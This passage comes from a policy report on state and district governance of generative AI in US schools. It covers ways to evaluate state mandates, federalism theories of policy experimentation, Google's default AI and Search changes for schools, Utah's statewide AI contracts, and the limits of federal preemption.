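Ballotpedia's running list is a reasonable place to start looking for the state documents. Web archives such as the Wayback Machine keep old copies of many pages, so a researcher can often find the first version and later changes, although the dates will be only approximate for pages that were rarely archived. The researcher should record the topics each version covers and the positions it takes, such as whether teachers may use detection software at all.

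Lee and colleagues' study of Virginia is a useful model for research on district policies. They sampled the state's 15 largest school divisions and 35 others chosen at random. As of June 2026, 19 of the 50 had published an AI policy and 27 had published guidelines. Only two of the 23 rural divisions had a policy. For 16 divisions, they also scored how strongly the documents enforced each of eight themes and how fully they explained it, on a scale from 0 to 4. Virginia passed its mandate in 2026, so these figures already give a baseline for the state, as long as later researchers adjust for the oversampling of large divisions.

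Their review lacks dates and can't include documents that divisions keep behind a staff login. School boards usually vote on policies in public meetings, so researchers could find the dates in the minutes and ask districts for the missing documents. They could then calculate the share of districts with a policy in each month since 2022, which would show whether the mandate states were adopting policies faster even before their mandates. Comparing the wording of policies would help detect copying. If a Michigan district's 2026 policy contained phrases found only in Ohio's model, it would be reasonable to count that policy as a spillover from Ohio's law.

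Researchers can use the deadlines to separate the effects of a legal duty from those of advice. A study running to the end of the 2027–28 school year would cover both Ohio's and Oklahoma's deadlines. Researchers could add Idaho, Maryland and Virginia once they establish when districts there must comply. Indiana and Michigan have guidance but no mandate, so comparing them with Ohio would show what the duty adds to advice. Pennsylvania's education department has published no guidance, so comparing that state with Ohio would show the combined effect of Ohio's law and advice.

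The dates when Ohio's school boards adopted their policies would also be informative. If most adopted one soon after the state published its model, six months before the deadline, having a text to copy probably mattered. If most acted in June, the deadline probably mattered, though boards often leave things until the last month for other reasons.

Researchers could also use Figlio and Özek's approach. Ohio's law should have had a larger effect in districts that had no policy when it passed than in those, like Worthington, that already had one. Districts without a policy would have been moving toward adopting one anyway, so researchers should compare Ohio's with districts in other states that also had no policy in mid-2025.

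Because so few states have mandates, the synthetic control method is more suitable than a comparison of averages. The method compares Ohio with a weighted average of states without mandates, perhaps 50 percent Indiana, 30 percent Michigan and 20 percent Pennsylvania. The researcher chooses the weights so that, in every month before the law, the weighted average share of districts with a policy matches Ohio's. The gap between Ohio and the weighted average after the law is the estimated effect.

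To judge whether the gap is unusual, the researcher repeats the exercise for each comparison state, as if that state had passed a mandate on the same day as Ohio. If Ohio has the largest gap of 25 states, the chance of that without a real effect is roughly 1 in 25, or 4 percent. With only nine comparison states, the lowest possible chance would be 1 in 10, which most researchers would not find convincing. The study would therefore need dated policies from about two dozen states without mandates, even if it studied only a few states that have them.

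The number of policies is a weak outcome because a district can adopt a policy without changing anything in its classrooms. Lee and colleagues found AI training in only eight of the 19 Virginia school divisions that had a policy.

A yearly survey could ask teachers whether students may use a chatbot to outline an essay in their class, and ask the students the same question. The share of students who give the same answer as their teacher would show whether the rule had reached them. The survey could also ask teachers in Oklahoma and elsewhere how often they review AI-produced material before using it in class. Oklahoma's law requires this review, according to Kiowa County Press' *As AI use in schools grows, lawmakers and districts scramble*.

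A yearly survey of 400 randomly chosen teachers per state could detect a change of roughly ten points in one state, though it would need more teachers if many taught at the same schools. A survey this large is practical. The phone study by Allcott and colleagues drew on a five-minute questionnaire answered by almost 108,000 educators. It asked when the school's phone policy had changed and whether anything else important, such as the principal, had changed at about the same time. An AI survey should ask the same about AI policies, phone bans and screen-time rules. The educators in the phone study were volunteers, though, and the volunteers for an AI survey might well be the teachers who use AI most.

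Test scores would be a poor main outcome. Burland and colleagues needed millions of students to detect the effect of locking phones away, and an AI policy that few teachers have read will probably have a smaller effect. The researchers could still collect scores, but they should not expect a useful answer from a handful of states.

A new survey can no longer show what Ohio's classrooms were like before the state's deadline. RAND's spring 2026 survey of districts may supply some of that baseline, though only from district leaders. Oklahoma is a better opportunity because researchers could still survey teachers and students there and in comparison states before its deadline, in spring 2027, and again in spring 2028. Some Oklahoma boards will have acted before the first survey, so researchers would have to use the date each district acted to separate those districts from the rest.

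## What the case suggests about governing general-purpose AI below the national level

If someone pays to survey Oklahoma's classrooms before and after the state's deadline, every other state can use the results for free. Some scholars of federalism think this is the best reason to let states set their own policies, because fifty governments can learn from one trial. Others think it explains why so few governments run trials. Schools offer evidence on both views. Generative AI is a general-purpose technology, useful for anything from lesson plans to payroll, and states had no national rule on how schools should handle it.

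### What variation needs before anyone learns from it

The simplest argument for leaving AI to states and districts is that each mistake affects fewer schools. If the federal government had set one policy for all schools in January 2023, it might well have chosen a block, because several of the largest districts were doing so. New York City's block affected only New York City, and the chancellor could drop it after four and a half months without persuading Congress.

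A system can limit the damage from a mistake without learning from it. *Learning from Difference* (2008), Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin's study of policymaking in the European Union, describes what a system needs to learn from its own variety, an arrangement they call experimentalist governance. Central and local authorities agree on broad goals and ways to measure progress, and local bodies choose how to pursue the goals. In return, local bodies report their results and let their peers compare them with others'. The authorities then revise the goals and methods in light of the reports. Under the EU's water law, for example, member states must bring their rivers and lakes to "good status", but they largely choose how and regularly report on progress.

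American schools have local freedom over AI, but no group of states has agreed on what AI in schools should achieve or how to measure it. Tennessee's yearly reports from school boards come closest to measuring results, but they cover what the boards intend to do, not what happened in classrooms. Some states revise their guidance often, and Arizona updated its guidance three times in less than two years, according to Harrison and Dusseault. But Memon and colleagues found that fewer than half of the state documents commit to a review cycle. Without reports from schools, officials can revise their advice when the software changes, but they can't tell whether the old advice worked.

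Harrison and colleagues sorted 39 states and territories by what they were doing about AI. Only 11 percent, about four, were "integrators", which were testing tools, measuring their effects, helping districts buy them and revising learning standards. The researchers mostly studied states already active on AI, so the national share is probably lower.

Louisiana and Indiana offer examples of more useful state experiments. Louisiana's state board paid for pilots of Amira, Zearn (a maths program) and Khanmigo (Khan Academy's AI tutor). The state measured and published the effects, and is using the results to decide what to try next. Indiana gave one-time grants for 2023–24 to 112 schools with more than 45,000 students in total, let each school choose its own AI platform, and published a final report. Letting schools choose probably made the pilot more popular but harder to learn from, because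 schools that chose one product may differ from those that chose another.

### Why a state might prefer to wait

Suppose a proper trial of an AI tutor costs $3 million, and the result is worth $1 million to each of ten states. The trial is worth $10 million to the ten together, but a state that pays for it alone loses $2 million, so each waits for another to run it. Susan Rose-Ackerman added elections to this problem in *Risk Taking and Reelection* (1980). A politician has to answer to voters if an experiment fails, but can avoid that risk by waiting and copying what works elsewhere. She concluded that state and local governments are likely to try too few new things.

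In *Experimentation in Federal Systems* (2015), Steven Callander and Bård Harstad describe a further problem. In their mathematical model, states choose both whether to experiment and which policy to try. A state learns most from neighbours whose policies resemble its own. States therefore make their policies more different than they should be, so that their neighbours have to experiment for themselves instead of relying on their results. Callander and Harstad propose that the central government let states experiment first and then impose a common policy. Each state then has a reason to experiment, because its own policy may become the common one.

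Some state agencies and schools held off on writing anything until needs became clear or a text appeared. This looks like the waiting Rose-Ackerman predicted, but hardly anyone could wait for results, because there were so few.

More states ran trials than a pure free-riding theory would predict. More than half of Harrison and Dusseault's early adopters had pilots, and Rhode Island offered Khanmigo to every district at no cost for two school years. One explanation is that politicians get credit as soon as they launch a pilot. An evaluation comes later, may be embarrassing, and mostly benefits other states, so states have more reason to skip it than any other part of the experiment.

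There is little sign that states made their guidance different so that neighbours couldn't use it, as in Callander and Harstad's model. No official has described doing this, and Kris Hagel encouraged other districts to use Peninsula's text. Callander and Harstad's remedy fits the case better, but it depends on the central government waiting until the states have results to compare. The states don't yet have results on AI in schools, because nobody has estimated the effect of any state's guidance or mandate.

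### Networks that gain when others copy

Charles Tyler and Heather Gerken explain in *The Myth of the Laboratories of Democracy* (2022) how new policies appear despite the free-rider problem. A state gains little when its neighbours copy its policy, but a national organisation that wants the same policy everywhere gains each time a state adopts it, so it has a reason to pay for the drafting and persuasion. Tyler and Gerken argue that networks of interest groups, activists and funders therefore do most of the work of developing new policies, while the states mainly enact them.

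The school documents support much of this, most clearly where several states took wording from TeachAI. Harrison and colleagues report that in Tennessee, the education group SCORE has helped vet AI tools, run a pilot and convene a working group of education leaders. Before Idaho had any guidance, Playlab led a project with the state's education department and Google that offered districts coaching and shared resources.

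State officials mostly told Harrison and colleagues that they wanted practical improvements, while these partners more often saw AI as an opportunity to redesign schooling. In the Idaho project, Google was also helping to prepare districts to use the kind of product it sells. If a state has only one AI official, who is overworked, that person may not notice how much of the state's thinking comes from its partners, or may have no alternative to relying on them.

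The networks explain the advice better than they explain the binding laws, which differ too much from one another to have come from a single template. Local people also contributed to the advice, most clearly in Washington state. Networks remove the work of drafting, but a widely cited toolkit is still a set of recommendations, and the number of citations doesn't show that it works.

### The case for one national rule

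One argument for a single national rule is that fifty sets of state rules burden the companies that make AI. In schools this burden has been light because nearly all the mandates apply to districts. Ohio's law, for example, places no requirements on companies. The burden could grow where rules affect how a product works. In Florida, an AI tutor needs a way to block students whose parents haven't given permission, while in Oklahoma it needs a way to block those whose parents have opted out. A large company can build both settings easily, but a small one may decide to sell in fewer states.

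There is stronger evidence for the other argument, that local choice leaves poorer districts behind. Harrison and colleagues warn that fragmented state action risks widening gaps, especially for districts with many high-need students, and surveys of training and policies already show such gaps. But requiring every district in the country to adopt a policy would not close them by itself, because a district with three schools could copy a federal model as quickly as Ohio's boards copied their state's without training its teachers any better.

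A national rule would have to choose among approaches before anyone knows which is best, and it would remove most of the differences between states that could let researchers find out. Congress would also have to set aside its own ban on federal control of the curriculum.

These objections are much weaker against a national rule about products. The decision to let a 14-year-old outline an essay with a chatbot depends on what the teacher wants the essay to teach. But every district needs to know whether it can turn off the AI features in a search engine sold to schools, and a single district has little influence over that. This is the strongest argument for acting nationally, and whether to do so became a practical question in 2026.

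### When the supplier sets the rule

When a state gives its districts only advice, many of a district's working rules come from the software it uses. Companies decide which ages may use a product, whether it is on by default and which parts an administrator can turn off. Jiang (2026) compared the main companies' choices at the start of the school year in *Schools Caught Flat-Footed After Google Makes Gemini Chatbot Available to All Students*.

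| Company | What school students could use in September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Google | Gemini in Google Classroom at all ages, in districts that had already given students access to Gemini |
| Microsoft | Copilot from age 13, once the district turns it on |
| OpenAI | No access to the free workspace for teachers; a teenagers' version of ChatGPT on personal accounts only |
| Anthropic | No access to Claude for minors; the classroom product is for teachers |

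School boards did not vote on these limits, and a board that wants its 12-year-olds to learn with Copilot cannot arrange it, whatever its state's guidance recommends.

Until August, Google had turned Gemini on in Classroom only for students aged 18 and over. It announced the change in June and told administrators they could switch Gemini off at any time. Even so, Michael Martin, the principal of Plymouth High School in Ohio, learned of the change from a news story. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates technology for children, said it "defaults to adoption rather than permission".

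The change also exposed a weakness in local policies that, like Ohio's model, allow only tools the district has approved. Approving a product gives a board little control if the product can change afterward. A district that had approved the Gemini app then found Gemini in Classroom as well, without having decided to add it.

In September, New York City and Los Angeles announced one-year moratoriums on students' use of generative AI. New York's applies to elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles's covers all grades on school devices, according to ABC News' *As Google threatens to cut schools' search access, Los Angeles blocks AI* (2026). Both districts planned to write policies during the year. But Google had also put AI into its search results, and administrators could not turn the search AI off, according to Common Sense Media's *What to know about Google turning on Gemini for schools*.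 In the group's tests, the AI search features completed all 180 homework assignments.

Google announced on 3 November that, from early 2027, both its AI tools and Google Search will be off by default for school students' accounts until an administrator turns them on, Rubin reports in *Google Says Schools Can't Have Search Without AI*. Chris Phillips, who runs Google's education business, told the New York Times that "Search and AI are deeply integrated" and that students in schools that ban AI will not have Search. In *Designing responsible AI for learning* (2026), Phillips presented the change as giving schools more control.

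Google's policy will let districts turn the AI tools off for the first time, and the tools will be off for students by default. Some education nonprofits told Rubin that Google had given schools what they asked for and explained it badly. But Google still doesn't offer administrators ordinary search results without AI, which New York's ban on AI for younger students requires. New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, accused the company of using "its monopoly power to force AI into our public schools". Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts wrote to Google's chief executive asking the company to reverse the policy.

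Google may have reasons unrelated to schools. Tracy Pizzo, who used to work on education at Google, suggested one in NPR's *Why is Google cutting off Search from AI-free schools?* (2026). Publishers had sued Google, arguing that its AI summaries were a separate product from Search, and the judge dismissed the cases after treating the two as one integrated product. An off switch for schools would be evidence that Google can separate them. Antitrust experts neither fully accepted nor rejected this theory, and Google did not answer NPR's questions about it. If Pizzo is right, lawsuits over publishers' income are affecting what students see on school laptops.

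Districts have some ways to avoid Google's AI search summaries. Fairfax County in Virginia wrote a browser plug-in that hides them, months before Google's announcement. Niles Community Schools in Michigan built a similar one and published it for anyone to use, warning that Google's frequent changes to its search page may break it. Securly, which sells web filters to schools, started blocking the summaries for its customers on 4 November. Los Angeles also turned them off, probably with another company's tool. The New York Times reported that New York, Los Angeles and Chicago are considering other search engines.

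Dropping Google altogether would be much harder. Many students do their schoolwork on Chromebooks, and *NYC schools’ standoff with Google over AI raises prospect of no search* (Gould, 2026) describes Google's products as ubiquitous in schools. Kelly Clancy, who campaigns for a total ban on AI in the city's schools, wants New York to use the dispute to "wean ourselves off of Google". A district with half a million students can at least threaten to leave, but one with three schools depends on the concessions that large districts win or on a free plug-in from Michigan.

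Kelly Gonez, a Los Angeles school board member, accused Google of holding districts "hostage" (Merod, 2026, *How are schools responding to Google's AI Search controversy?*). Patricia Burch, a professor of education at the University of Southern California, thinks the argument came too late. She told Rubin that the important decisions, including who owns the data, are made in product design and in the contract process.

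### Utah's contracts

Utah has gone further than most states in using contracts to shape how schools use AI. After publishing a framework for districts in April 2024, the state ran a tender for AI tools. A state board memo in August 2024 named SchoolAI, MagicSchool AI and Skillstruck as the winners, and districts can buy their tools at a set price for five academic years. Government Technology's *ASU+GSV 2025* (2025) reports that any publicly funded school may join, and that Matt Winters, the state's AI education specialist, said the process took only five months.

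In April 2025 SchoolAI estimated that about 80 percent of Utah's districts were using its product (Deseret News, 2025). That month Winters said that more than half of districts had an AI policy. The company's estimate may include districts where only one school used the product. Still, more districts seem to have taken up the contract than followed the advice to write a policy, although the state required neither.

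Districts have a reason to join a state contract for AI software. They get a lower price and software that the state has already checked, while a district that stays out has to negotiate alone. The contract also matters because of federal privacy law, which lets a school give a company student records without parents' consent if the company performs a service for the school and the school keeps direct control over how the company uses the records. A contract is a natural way to establish that control, and a state's lawyers are likely to write a better one than a small district could.

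In 2026 Utah added Google's Gemini for Education. From the 2026–27 school year, the state's roughly 680,000 students and 28,000 educators can use it, and Google may not train its models on their conversations, according to the Utah State Board of Education's *USBE adopts Gemini for Education to enhance student learning and teacher support*. Districts decide whether to take part. Winters told KSL NewsRadio that many schools already used Google's tools and that a major aim was to put them under one statewide privacy framework.

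The arrangement also shows the limits of contracts. Google will train teachers who opt in and provide free AI courses until December 2027. This will help schools with little money for training, but it will also make it harder to switch to another company later. The privacy terms protect students' data, but Google still designs the product. Utah's districts can refuse Gemini, but those that do so by blocking all of Google's AI face the same loss of Search as New York.

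Few states could easily copy Utah. In the survey by Harrison and colleagues, 12 of 28 states and territories had helped or planned to help districts with buying or prices, and 15 had made or planned a list of vetted tools. Winters credits Utah's years of earlier spending, including free high-speed internet for every public school and a recurring $20 million grant for devices, coaching and software. Harrison and Dusseault suggest that other states negotiate contracts like Utah's, but they acknowledge that few agencies have the procurement or legal staff to keep up with the market.

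A state's contract terms cover only its own schools. If several states bought together, they could ask for things that no district can get alone, such as a search engine without AI or a year's notice before a new feature reaches students. Customers would then be setting a kind of national rule without Congress.

### What the federal government can reach

President Trump's administration has promoted AI in schools while trying to restrain state laws about AI. Its actions reach school rules to different degrees.

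| Federal action | What it does | Effect on school rules |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order on AI education, April 2025 | Creates a White House task force and a student competition; tells the Education Department to favour AI in grants for teacher training | Encouragement and training money, but no duty on districts |
| Education Department grant priority, proposed July 2025 | Lets the department prefer applicants whose projects teach AI or use it in teaching | Only on those that apply |
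| Executive order on state AI laws, December 2025 | Sets up a Justice Department team to challenge state AI laws; tells agencies to consider grant conditions; calls for a national law | Little direct effect, and possible pressure through grants |
| Main bills on frontier AI in Congress, December 2026 | Would regulate the developers of the most powerful models | None on classroom rules |

In a grant competition, the department can accept only projects that fit the priority, give them extra points or simply invite them. A district that wants the money may plan more AI training as a result, but one that never applies is unaffected. Larger districts are more likely to have someone who writes grant applications, so the money may go first to districts that are already ahead.

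The December 2025 order is less of a threat to state rules for schools than it sounds. A president can't repeal a state law by order, so the Justice Department would have to persuade a court that the law conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute. The order also asks for a proposed national law that would override state AI laws, but it tells the drafters to exempt child safety protections and states' own purchase and use of AI. Rules for public schools fall mostly under the second exception and partly under the first. These exceptions apply only to the proposed law, so the Justice Department could in theory still challenge a state law on AI in schools.

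A federal preemption challenge to Ohio's mandate would be difficult. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a federal law overrides state law only if it regulates private parties, and that Congress can't tell a state legislature what it may or may not enact. Ohio's mandate is directed at the state's own school boards. State laws that put duties on companies, such as companion chatbot laws, are much more vulnerable to preemption, and some of them protect the same children.

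The order doesn't seem to have discouraged legislatures from passing laws on AI in schools. Four states passed mandates after the order, in 2026, and two of them, Idaho and Oklahoma, have Republican governors and legislatures. Harrison and Dusseault expected legislators to face growing tension between the federal push for deregulation and local worries about AI.

Congress has not settled how far states may govern AI. The AI policy publication Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) that none of the three main proposals on frontier AI would override stronger state laws. A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in the autumn would have overridden some, though the company promised to rewrite that part, according to The Next Web. None of these proposals would set rules for schools on when students may use chatbots. Congress could more easily require companies that sell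 to schools to offer search without AI, because that rule would apply to private parties and leave teaching to the districts.

### Other public services

Much of this also applies to hospitals, libraries, courts and benefits offices, which buy software from companies that add AI to it. A library that bans AI summaries on its public computers faces the same problem as Fairfax County and may need a similar plug-in. A state can negotiate prices and privacy terms for its clinics, as Utah did for its schools. Agencies in different states can copy one another's policies without learning whether the policies worked, and the same few national organisations may supply the wording.

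Schools are unusual in several ways. They mostly serve minors, so companies' age limits apply and parents expect a say. Student records have their own federal privacy law, and the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act restricts what online services may collect from children under 13. Students also have to attend, whereas an adult who dislikes a library's software can usually go elsewhere.

Schoolwork also differs from the work of other public services. If a caseworker uses AI to draft a clear and accurate letter about someone's benefits, the office has done its job better. But a student's essay has little value except as a way for the student to learn, so even an excellent essay by a chatbot doesn't serve its purpose. Much of the states' advice, and nearly all the trouble over cheating, comes from this difference. Rules for other services will probably cover errors, confidentiality and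 responsibility for decisions in more detail.

Schools are also unusual in who governs them. The head of a state agency can normally order its staff to follow a policy on AI, so advice to the agency can quickly become a rule. A state education department usually has no such power over school districts, whose boards answer to their own voters. This slows the state down, but it gives parents a local board to complain to. Members of the parents' group Schools Beyond Screens LA spoke at a meeting of the Los Angeles school board's AI committee on Friday 13 November, and by Monday Google's AI summaries had disappeared from the district's devices.
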